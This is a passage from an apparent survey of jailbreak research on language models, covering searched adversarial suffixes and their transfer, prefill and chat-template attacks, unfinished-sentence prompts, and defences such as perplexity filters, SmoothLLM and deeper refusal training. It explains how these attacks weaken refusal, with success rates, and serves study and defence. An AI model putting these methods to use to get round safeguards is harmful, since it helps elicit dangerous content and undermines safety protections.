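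Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, looked for this pattern in Qwen3-1.7B. They split its chains of thought into sentences, identified those about safety and calculated their share of the tokens. On unaltered SORRY-Bench requests, the share was 36.8% in refusals and 17.6% in harmful responses. They repeated the measurement on StrataSword, a set of jailbreaks at three levels of complexity:

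| Complexity | Average reasoning tokens | Safety share in refusals | Safety share in harmful responses | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| Level 2 | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Level 3 | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

From level 1 to level 3, the reasoning nearly tripled in length, yet attack success rose from 9% to 58%. Most of the extra tokens were not about safety. As with gpt-oss-20b's mentions of policy, though, it is uncertain whether writing about safety leads to refusal or the reverse, because a model that has decided to refuse will naturally write more about safety.

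Wei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why complex prompts need more safety reasoning. They represent a prompt as the average of one harmful concept, c₀, and k harmless ones:

x₀ = (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₖ) / (k + 1)

The harmful concept has a weight of 1/(k + 1), which shrinks as the prompt gains harmless material. In a simplified model of how a language model learns from its context, the number of safety-related reasoning steps needed for refusal grows at least in proportion to k. Real prompts do not divide neatly into concepts, so the proof illustrates the idea more than it confirms it.

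In a training experiment, they intervened on the reasoning itself by training models to begin with safety reasoning and rewarding them for matching its depth to the complexity of the request. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 68.7% to 5.6%. However, the training also rewarded the model directly for refusing harmful requests, so the drop cannot be attributed to better reasoning alone.

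Researchers can test how the amount of reasoning affects safety by changing a model's effort setting, without retraining it. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, used prompts whose harmful purpose a model had to work out from information in the text. With about 64,000 tokens of context, gpt-oss-120b responded safely 12% of the time at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. With 16,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b did so 7%, 60% and 76% of the time. Fu and colleagues also read gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and found that it pieced the purpose together but failed to recognise it as harmful in 72.7% of responses at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. More reasoning helped here at least in part because the model more often considered whether the purpose was harmful.

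The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite result in Chen and colleagues' tests, even though StrongREJECT's plain requests contain nothing to distract them. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests why. It traces harmful answers to a habit of trying to solve whatever the user asks, regardless of harm. A model with that habit can neglect safety in its reasoning even without an attack. The paper's remedy is to train models on a new reasoning structure that includes a step for assessing harm. Training on 500 examples caused over-refusal, which became almost negligible with 3,000.

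Once reasoning takes a direction, it tends to stay on it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) finds that the reasoning of four models mostly stayed safe throughout, and that when it did turn harmful, the models rarely recovered. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) report that one distilled model's written reasoning reinforces its refusals. However, Roe and colleagues saw gpt-oss-20b begin a chain of thought by planning to comply and end it by refusing.

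If the early direction matters this much, it may be safest to assess a request before starting any work on it. Chen and colleagues trained models to make this assessment before they start reasoning. For the 7-billion-parameter model, attack success fell from 66.0% to 5.4% on StrongREJECT and from 64.4% to 18.8% on WildJailbreak, while its score on a mathematics competition fell from 50% to 46%. This result limits the claim that safety depends on the content of the reasoning, because here the model can refuse without reasoning. In both this method and Wei and colleagues', the model considers whether to help before it considers how.

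A direct test would hold the request and the number of reasoning tokens constant, change only what the reasoning is about, and count the harmful answers. None of these studies does that. Zhao and colleagues varied the length of off-topic reasoning and measured an internal signal, while Wu and colleagues varied length without controlling the content. The idea that content matters more than length explains the existing results well, but it still lacks a decisive test.

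## Suffixes added to the user's message

Some suffixes are in ordinary language, such as an instruction to answer in a list or the sentence about calcium carbonate in the kettle example. Others are strings of tokens found by automated search. These often look like nonsense, with pieces of words, code and punctuation in no readable order.

### What the search looks for

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made suffixes found by search a standard red-teaming tool. Handwritten jailbreaks had shown that a model that begins its answer by agreeing to help usually goes on to help. The search therefore favours text that makes an agreeable opening more probable, and it needs no example of a harmful answer. It changes only the prompt and leaves the safety-trained model as it is.

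The method, which researchers call GCG, uses calculations from inside the model, so running it requires the model's weights. Zou and colleagues tested it on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, they succeeded on 99% with Vicuna and 56% with Llama 2. They also searched for one suffix that would work on 25 requests at once, then tried it on 100 others, where it succeeded on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2.

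The second result suggests that a single string can weaken refusal in general, but the new requests were not very different from the earlier ones. All of them came from AdvBench, and Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) point out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that 25 of its instructions contain the word "bomb".

### Transfer to other models

The search requires access that closed models do not give attackers, so the more alarming claim in 2023 was that suffixes found on open models also worked on closed ones. Zou and colleagues tested this with 388 requests and, for comparison, included a plain-language suffix instructing the model to begin its answer agreeably.

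| What followed the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain-language suffix | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffix searched on Vicuna models | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix searched on Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four searched suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

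The plain-language suffix was an explicit request for the kind of opening that the search targeted, but it added about five points at most. The suffixes found by search did far better on every model except Claude 2. The last row counts a request as answered if any of the four suffixes worked, so it allows more attempts than the other rows. PaLM 2 had eight attempts per suffix and the other models had one, so its column is not strictly comparable with theirs.

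Meade and colleagues tested transfer among 13 open models and found it much less reliable. They repeated the search on the same combinations of models, but used more varied requests and a classifier model as the judge, where earlier work had matched phrases. The suffixes worked on some of the other models but added nothing on average on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes found using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not transfer to the 13-billion version, or the other way round. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4.

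### Why transfer is uneven

The target's safety training seems to matter most. The three model families that resisted best in Meade and colleagues' tests, Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, were all trained on preferences between replies, although transfer also failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no such safety training. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies were generally easy to attack, even when they looked safe on direct requests. Saferpaca-7B, for example, gave harmful responses to 2.1% of direct requests across five sets, close to the 1.0% for the preference-trained Starling. But as a group, the imitation-trained models were vulnerable on more of the requests and after a shorter search. The two groups also came from different developers and used different data, so preference training alone may not explain the difference.

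Suffixes can also transfer more easily between related models. Zou and colleagues suggest that their suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), which uses a different search, reports suffixes that transfer within one model family from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) examines a related attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Suffixes designed to work on several tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B, the model used for the search, and 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models. They largely failed on other families, with 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash as the main exception. The Llama 2 results show that suffixes do not always transfer even within a family.

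A suffix can also overfit to the models or the request used in the search. Zou and colleagues saw success on closed models rise during the first half of a search and then fall, even as the suffix kept improving on the models used for the search. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar effect across requests. Suffixes that had scored poorly in the search worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for those that had scored well. The paper hypothesizes that a long search adapts the suffix to the exact wording of one request.

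Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict transfer. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models, and tried every suffix on the other requests. They also calculated each model's refusal direction, r, which is the average internal activity on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. As with the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found in Qwen3-14B, adding or removing it changes whether a model refuses. A suffix's push is how far it moves the model away from that pattern:

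push = ⟨a(request), r⟩ − ⟨a(request + suffix), r⟩

Here a is the model's activity at the end of the user's message, and the brackets measure how much of it lies along r. For an otherwise average case, a one-standard-deviation increase in push was associated with odds of success about 3 times higher on Llama 3.2 and 21 to 37 times higher on the other three models. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one was a much weaker predictor of success.

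This may also explain why, in the same study, suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, transferred to Qwen 2.5 better than Qwen's transferred to Llama. A push strong enough for the more resistant model may be more than enough for the other. The evidence is mostly correlational, however. When Ball and colleagues changed the search to reward a larger push, success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting and fell below 1.4% at the strongest settings.

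### How a suffix captures the model's attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced the suffixes' effect to the chat template's markers, which are the last tokens before the answer. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model produces its first word from the information gathered at these markers.

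Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. The researchers blocked attention from the suffix to those last markers in 1,000 successful attacks. Nearly all the attacks then failed, while blocking the suffix's other connections stopped them only occasionally. When the researchers wrote an agreeable opening into the model's answer, the block still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. The suffix therefore does more than produce the opening that the search aimed for.

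They also ran the test in reverse, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests. In each pair, they took what attention had delivered to the markers in the successful attack and copied it into the failed one. This alone made the failed attack succeed in most pairs. Together, the two tests are good evidence of a causal route in this model.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how strongly a suffix dominates the markers by splitting the information that reaches them into contributions from each part of the prompt, which add up to 1. Searched suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other kinds they tried, including handwritten instructions to comply. The harmful request contributed very little. This fits Ball and colleagues' result, since a model that takes in little of the request just before answering would show less of the activity associated with refusal.

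Suffixes that dominated more also tended to work on more requests, with a moderate correlation of 0.55 in one layer of the model. The relationship held even among attacks the model refused, so it does not simply reflect which attacks succeeded.

The finding also led to a defence that needs no retraining. Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of attention connections from the user's text to the final markers. On a collection of existing attack prompts, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, and scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most about two points. The suffixes came from searches on undefended models, so an attacker who ran a new search against the defended model might do better. All three models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

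Searched text can also come before the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found that success rates changed substantially when they searched for a prefix instead of a suffix, or moved the searched tokens at test time. An evaluation that tries only suffixes can miss a weakness to the same kind of text elsewhere in the message.

### Filters for improbable text

Because searched suffixes look like nonsense, a filter can try to catch them before the model answers. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of n tokens:

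log perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) set the threshold just high enough to let every plain AdvBench request through. The filter caught at least 99% of prompts with suffixes found by search on each of five models. It also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked the text in short stretches, which is too many for a service that rejects every flagged prompt.

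Jain and colleagues then let the attacker adapt by making the search favour suffixes that were probable text as well as effective. The search could not achieve both, and as the weight on probable text grew, the success rate fell below that of harmful requests with no suffix. They concluded that filters might work better for language than they had for images, but warned that better search methods could change this.

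A year later, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) reported a less hopeful result in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Their filter used counts of adjacent token pairs in a trillion-token collection of text, and they set it to let 99.9% of ordinary text through. It stopped searched attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but made little difference once the researchers adapted them. Averaged over ten models, GCG's success rate was 28% without the filter and 24% with it. A stronger attack, which combines a searched suffix with a handwritten template around the request, went from 89% to 82%. By comparison, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request in fluent prose succeeded 13% of the time.

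The two studies differ in how strong the adapted attacks were and how strict the filter was. Jain and colleagues' filter rejected ordinary text far more often, and a stricter filter leaves the attacker fewer suffixes to choose from. Neither study shows a filter that is both strict enough to stop an adapted search and lenient enough for everyday use.

### Altering the input

Another defence relies on the fragility of suffixes found by automated search. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could push its success rate below 1%. Their defence makes several copies of the whole prompt, changes random characters in each, and gets a response to every copy. It then returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether the attack worked. If each altered copy has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, a majority of five copies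 defeats it about 94% of the time.

Robey and colleagues report that the defence also held against GCG attacks adapted to it, and that it slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. However, it multiplies the computation required because the model must answer every copy. The mathematical guarantee also holds only if a suffix stops working once enough characters change. It therefore does not cover plain-language suffixes, which are still readable with a few typing errors.

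Rewriting the prompt has a similar effect. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each message, the attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix. The quality of answers to ordinary instructions dropped by 10% to 15%. The researchers also showed that an attacker with full access to a paraphrasing model could find text that made it reproduce a string found by search exactly, so the attack would survive paraphrasing.

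### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data so that the model learns to refuse them. In image recognition, effective versions generate new attacks against the model throughout training. This was too slow for language models in 2023, when finding one suffix could take hours. Jain and colleagues instead used handwritten attacks from an existing collection. The resulting models still complied with 95% or 96% of the requests with suffixes found by search, about the same as without the extra training.

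Later defences trained models on more varied attacks, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same weakness. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. Against Circuit Breakers, which trains models on a mixture of generated attacks, they succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench. They did not test SmoothLLM.

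Nasr and colleagues beat Circuit Breakers without using a GCG suffix. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model that proposed attack text and improved with feedback. They describe GCG-type searches as still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with readable text. A defence that stops nonsense strings may therefore remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

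### Suffixes in 2025 and 2026

Recent open models mostly resist plain-language suffixes. When Li and colleagues added imitation reasoning as a suffix, attack success across 32 models rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points without extended reasoning and 2.8 with it, far less than when they put the same text inside the model's answer. Some models were much more vulnerable than average. With such a suffix, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 7.9% of AdvBench requests, but the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so for 58.6%. Further training for reasoning had apparently undone much of the model's resistance.

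Searched suffixes remain a greater threat to open models. In the same study, ready-made suffixes ranked among the most effective of 56 jailbreak techniques. They came with the request sets, so the result shows that old suffixes still transfer to new models. A new search on each model might have found stronger ones.

New searches do not always succeed. In Boreiko and colleagues' tests without the filter, GCG alone reached 70% on Vicuna-13B but only 10% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Combining the template with a searched suffix reached 97% on the same Llama model. Since the template could account for much of that figure, a report of a suffix attack should state what other text surrounded the request.

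*Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists recent search methods that change the starting text, the target or the position of the searched tokens, and adds its own way of choosing among candidates. Developers of open models should expect attackers to run such searches directly on the released weights, and can do the same before release. An outside attacker of a closed model usually has to rely on suffixes transferring from other models. In the 2026 agent tests, transfer between model families largely failed. A low attack success rate with transferred suffixes is therefore weak evidence that a model would withstand a search run on its own weights.

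## Text placed in the model's own answer, and unfinished sentences

Moving a suffix from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's answer, where it becomes a response prefix, greatly weakens refusal on most open models and some commercial ones.

### The same text in two positions

Li and colleagues at Huawei compared the two positions, suffix and response prefix, on 32 open models from 13 families, ranging from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They had Qwen3-14B rewrite each harmful request as the first line of a chain of thought aimed at fulfilling it. A stronger version added a fixed sentence before and after that line. For the kettle request, the line would state an intention to find good ways of removing limescale. They used the same text in both positions and did not tailor it to the model being tested.

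As a response prefix, the text raised average attack success by 41.4 percentage points when the models answered without extended reasoning and by 34.6 points when they reasoned first. As a suffix, it raised average success by only 5.0 and 2.8 points, respectively. The 41.4-point rise was a 3.4-fold increase, which implies that the average went from about 17% to about 59%. Attack success against ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

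For models that reason first, much of the harmful text was in the reasoning. With the stronger text, nine such models had these average rates on SORRY-Bench:

| Position of the text | Harmful reasoning | Harmful final answer | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the user's message | 6.7% | 8.5% | 11.8% |
| Start of the model's response | 26.0% | 16.6% | 32.5% |

The gap between the two positions is 8 points when judging only the final answers and 21 when judging everything. Some of the reasoning judged harmful may have been mislabeled. Li and colleagues note that their judge, a safety classifier, sometimes flagged reasoning that discussed a harmful request but led to a refusal. They ran the judge nine times on each response and took the majority verdict, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

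### Commercial models

Li and colleagues also supplied response text to seven commercial models, testing one of them through two interfaces.

| Model | No added text, AdvBench | No added text, XSTest | Text supplied, AdvBench | Text supplied, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (fill-in-the-middle) | 40.58% | 53.50% | 93.46% | 92.00% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.77% | 0.00% | 83.85% | 73.00% |
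| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.54% | 1.00% | 75.77% | 66.50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (chat prefix) | 1.73% | 0.00% | 59.62% | 45.00% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.50% | 2.50% | 7.31% | 12.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92% | 1.50% | 3.46% | 2.50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.73% | 1.50% | 1.15% | 1.00% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.19% | 0.00% | 0.19% | 0.50% |

The paper's text reports the rise from 0.77% to 83.85% for Gemini 3 Pro, but its table lists those figures under Gemini 3 Flash.

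The low rates have different causes. Anthropic's interface let users write the start of Claude Sonnet 4.5's response, so the 3.46% is evidence that the model resisted this particular text. For the GPT models, the researchers sent the text as an assistant message through the standard chat interface. If the service treats the message as a finished turn and starts a new one, the model never has to continue the text, and the low rate shows little about what would happen if it did. Grok's service returned errors for some requests, so its rate partly reflects a separate safety mechanism.

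DeepSeek V3.2 answered 1.7% of AdvBench requests through its chat interface and 40.6% through its fill-in-the-middle interface, which developers use to fill a gap in existing text. The requests had no added text in either case, so the difference came from the interface alone, possibly because a completion interface does not present the request as a user's turn in a conversation.

### Tests on newer open models

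FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, has run the largest tests of response prefixes. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open models with 23 kinds of prefix. For each of 179 harmful requests, they wrote five versions of each kind, which gave an attacker 115 attempts per request. For comparison, they made each request 115 times without a prefix. They counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models both rated it harmful, and neither judge saw the prefix.

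The equal number of attempts matters because repeating a direct request was enough to get harmful answers from some models. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the direct requests. With supplied openings, that rate approached 100% for nearly all of the large recent models. Qwen3-Next Thinking had the lowest rate, at 75%. No single kind of opening worked on more than about a third of the requests to that model, except one that imitated its own reasoning about harm, which worked on 54.8%.

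The content of the opening made a large difference. Across six models, a general statement of willingness to help succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests, while one that named the request succeeded on 47.1%. The most effective kind, which imitated system messages or policies, succeeded on 73.7%. Openings with reversed or broken-up text did badly. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

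When the supplied text was in the reasoning channel of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, all the openings together succeeded on only 25% of requests. That rose to at least 99% when the researchers left the reasoning empty and supplied the start of the final answer. Skipping the reasoning also made the model less capable, lowering its score on a set of maths problems from 96.2% by between 10 and 54 points, depending on the opening. Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests call for facts more than reasoning, so the loss would not always matter to an attacker.

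In November 2026, FAR.AI found the same weakness in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they supplied the opening of its answer, the highest rate of harmful help they saw was 99.4%. They used the same short text for every request, so an attacker who has it can reuse it without any skill.

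### Training that shapes the first few words

Li and colleagues kept the wording the same, but moving the text into the model's own turn also replaced the first words of the answer and made the text the last thing the model read before writing. Researchers have based a different explanation on each of these three changes.

The first explanation is that safety training mostly changes which words a model is likely to begin with. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and call it shallow safety alignment. In their tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases.

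"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" shows that a refusal phrase alone can make a base model, which has had no safety training, look safe. Starting the model's answer with a short refusal reduced the rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Ordinary text rarely goes from a refusal straight to helping, and the base models had already learned that pattern. Safety training can therefore achieve a low harmfulness rate just by making refusal phrases more likely.

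To see whether training does take this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base version at every position in a set of harmful answers. At position k, they measured

Dₖ = Σᵥ π_trained(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × log [π_trained(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ÷ π_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)]

where x is the request, y₁ … yₖ₋₁ is the harmful answer so far, and the sum runs over every token v that could come next. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. When the researchers supplied more and more of the harmful answer, attack success rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

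The usual training methods explain why later positions change so little. People who write example refusals do not begin them with harmful help, so supervised fine-tuning seldom includes examples of stopping partway. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses. A model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

Qi and colleagues' experiments used 7-billion-parameter models, but later work found the same pattern in stronger ones. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied the start of a harmful answer to AdvBench requests and looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. With 25 tokens supplied, refusal rates fell from about 100% to below 10% on open models, including gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but was below 25% with 100 tokens supplied. This doesn't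 conflict with Li and colleagues' result for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the text they supplied only announced an intention to help, while these prefixes contained actual harmful answers.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) links the effect of an answer's opening words to the model's training data. The researchers supplied the first two tokens of a base model's answers to maths problems. The best opening raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy from 42% to 78%, without any instruction to reason. That opening included the word "okay", which also began 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the model's training data. The researchers then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of that data and retrained the model. Accuracy with a "chicken" opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

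Wang and colleagues found that short openings also change whether a model refuses or complies, and that the different behaviours correspond to different types of training data. The retraining experiment provides causal evidence for maths, but for refusal they report only a correspondence. Still, the results suggest that an opening may affect a model by resembling the start of documents in which help, or refusal, usually follows, without persuading the model of anything.

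### The chat template as a boundary

The second explanation is that models learn to refuse where the template's markers show that the user has finished and a reply is due. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ChatBug* by changing the markers without adding any text. They sent all 520 AdvBench requests to four open models and judged the replies with a safety classifier.

| What the model received | Vicuna | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
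|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request in the model's own template | 3.7% | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The request with all markers removed | 40.4% | 55.6% | 12.7% | 50.0% |
| The request in OpenAI's ChatML template | 37.9% | 9.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| The model's own template, with a fixed opening for the answer | 89.4% | 83.8% | 36.4% | 84.2% |

Removing the markers raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 50% for the same requests. The rate for GPT-3.5, the only closed model on which Jiang and colleagues could run this test, rose from 6.3% to 76.9%. Replacing the markers with those of another model raised the rate much less on every open model except Vicuna. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over from one template to another. Refusal in most of these models seems to depend on some sign that a turn has ended, but not necessarily on the exact markers used in training.

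On all four models, supplying an opening weakened refusal more than removing the markers did, so the boundary they mark cannot explain the whole effect of a response prefix. Both changes also made other attacks more effective. For example, suffixes found by automated search succeeded on 32.9% of requests to Llama 2, but on 51.2% without the markers and 68.3% with a supplied opening. The best wording for an opening varies by model. A fixed opening worked better than one that named the request on Mistral (83.8% against 53.9%) and Llama 2 (36.4% against 20.8%), but FAR.AI found the reverse on later models.

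Reinserting the markers that open an assistant turn can restore refusal partway through an answer. Zhang and colleagues paused the model at regular intervals, made a separate copy of the conversation, inserted the markers there, and let the model write up to 20 tokens. If it refused, they stopped the answer. Otherwise they discarded the copy and let the original continue. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95%, even after 500 tokens of supplied harmful text. The model could evidently still recognise the harm, and it refused when placed at a point where replies normally begin.

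### Unfinished sentences

An unfinished sentence also calls for a continuation. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, tested this on six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. They report writing 210 harmful questions and comparing each complete question with versions that replaced the question mark with a comma and the start of another clause. As a harmless example, the kettle question would continue with a few words that begin to name a method, leaving the model to finish the sentence.

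The unfinished versions drew harmful answers more often on every model. The newer models were more resistant to both versions. A response counted as a success if the judge, another Gemma model, gave it any harmfulness score above zero, so the success rates include answers of little use to an attacker.

The experiment may also have removed the boundary between turns. In one printed example, Qwen3-32B responded to a complete question by continuing the user's message, which Hugging Face warns can happen when the assistant marker is missing. If the models received plain text without a chat template, even the complete questions lacked some of the usual protection. Comparing them with the unfinished versions would still show the effect of breaking off the sentence, but that effect might be smaller in an ordinary chat.

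The models often finished the harmful sentence and refused only in the next one, and an instruction not to stop delayed the refusal further. An evaluator who searches the response for a refusal phrase would count such an answer as safe, even though it contains harmful content.

Kim and colleagues tried nine ways of continuing the question. Clauses that began to name a method or started a numbered step produced the most harmful answers. Hypothetical and corrective openings made the models safer than the complete question did. The researchers suggest that a hypothetical phrase turns the request into a scenario, and that a correction prompts the model to reconsider what came before, but they did not test either suggestion separately. The result does show that whether an unfinished sentence weakens refusal depends partly on its opening words, which affect what can naturally follow.

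### Do the latest words dominate?

The third explanation is Li and colleagues' own. They argue that a model pays most attention to the last few tokens before it writes. Let U be the user's request, A the added text and S the template markers. The information the model gathers is a weighted sum,

output = α_U V_U + α_A V_A + α_S V_S

where each V is the information from one part of the prompt and each α is the share of attention that part receives. With a suffix, the order is U, A, S. If the last part gets nearly all the attention, the output is close to V_S, the information from the markers. With a response prefix, the order is U, S, A, and the output is close to V_A. The added text is more harmful than the markers, so the response prefix should be the stronger attack.

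The argument depends on the assumption that the last part dominates. Li and colleagues say this holds in many models and layers, and they call the proof simplified. They also measured how uncertain gpt-oss-20b was about each next token. A response prefix raised its uncertainty throughout the answer, while a suffix barely changed it. The two positions therefore affect the model differently, but this doesn't show that attention to the latest words is the cause.

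Other results count against a strong version of the assumption, in which the request gets almost no attention. In FAR.AI's tests, general openings that did not name the request succeeded on about 20% of requests, so the models must still have been drawing on the request to give relevant answers. Ben-Tov and colleagues showed that suffixes found by search strongly influence the markers that follow them. Those markers therefore carry information from earlier text, but the formula treats V_S as harmless whatever comes before it.

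The unfinished sentences are also hard to explain with this argument. Words that begin to name a method and words that introduce a hypothetical are both harmless in themselves and both come last in the prompt, but they moved harmfulness in opposite directions. One could assign the first kind a higher "harmful score", but that only restates the result unless someone can measure the score without looking at the model's answer.

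ChatBug's results fit both explanations. Removing the markers makes the harmful request the latest text, so it should also lead to more harmful answers under the attention argument. Reinserting the markers partway through an answer makes them the latest text, which should help under either explanation. Zhang and colleagues made a more useful comparison when they tried to detect harmful answers from the model's internal activity. Activity at a reinserted marker was a much clearer signal than activity at an inserted line break, although each was the latest token, so position alone does not explain the difference. However, the test measured how well a classifier could recognise harm, not how often the model refused.

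Recent text probably has a strong influence, but its content and its place in the conversation matter too. An experiment could separate these effects by adding neutral words after the supplied text in the assistant's turn, so that the supplied text is no longer last. If the latest words dominate, the model should refuse more often as the neutral passage grows.

### Training models to refuse later in an answer

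Developers can extend safety training that covers only the start of an answer so that it covers later parts too. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that begin with a harmful response and then change to a refusal. They report that this often made models more robust to openings supplied by an attacker, suffixes found by search, and repeated sampling. Li and colleagues point to a 2025 method that trains models to refuse at any point in the response.

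This kind of training helps less as the supplied text gets longer. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 that had learned to refuse partway through. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it refused between 47% and 61% of requests on four request sets, while the original model refused at most 1.3%. About half of the attacks still worked, and they conclude that deeper training mainly moves the point of failure further into the answer. The training did not increase over-refusal, as the trained model refused 12.8% of harmless XSTest prompts and the original refused 14.0%.

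*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of safety training and compares this staged method with the standard one on three models. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, the staged method suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly on average. It also made the models more resistant to supplied openings, which the paper attributes to stronger suppression deeper in the answer. But suppression was stronger at nearly every position, including the first few, so the comparison does not show that depth was the cause.

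Training a model on attacks can almost eliminate harmful answers to the same kinds of attack. Jiang and colleagues trained Vicuna on examples with altered markers and supplied openings. After 20 passes through the data, the rate of harmful answers fell to zero for attacks that altered the markers and to 6.4% or less for attacks that supplied an opening. The model's score on a general conversation test fell from 6.28 to 6.02. The final test used only kinds of attack the model had seen in training.

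Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 to refuse immediately after some types of unfinished sentence, then tested it on all nine types. Among the types used in training, refusal improved greatly for sentences that begin to name a method but hardly changed for others. Among the types left out of training, refusal clearly improved only for sentences that start a numbered step, and it got worse for several others. The researchers think the model learned to recognise distinctive phrases but missed common ones that also appear in harmless text.

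The same training made Qwen3-4B refuse sooner but give more harmful answers overall. Qwen usually handles a harmful request by reinterpreting it safely, and Kim and colleagues suggest that forcing it into a different style of refusal disrupted this. They also tried strengthening the internal units associated with ending a sentence. Moderate strengthening produced more immediate refusals, but too much made the models write unrelated text.

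### Restricting supplied openings

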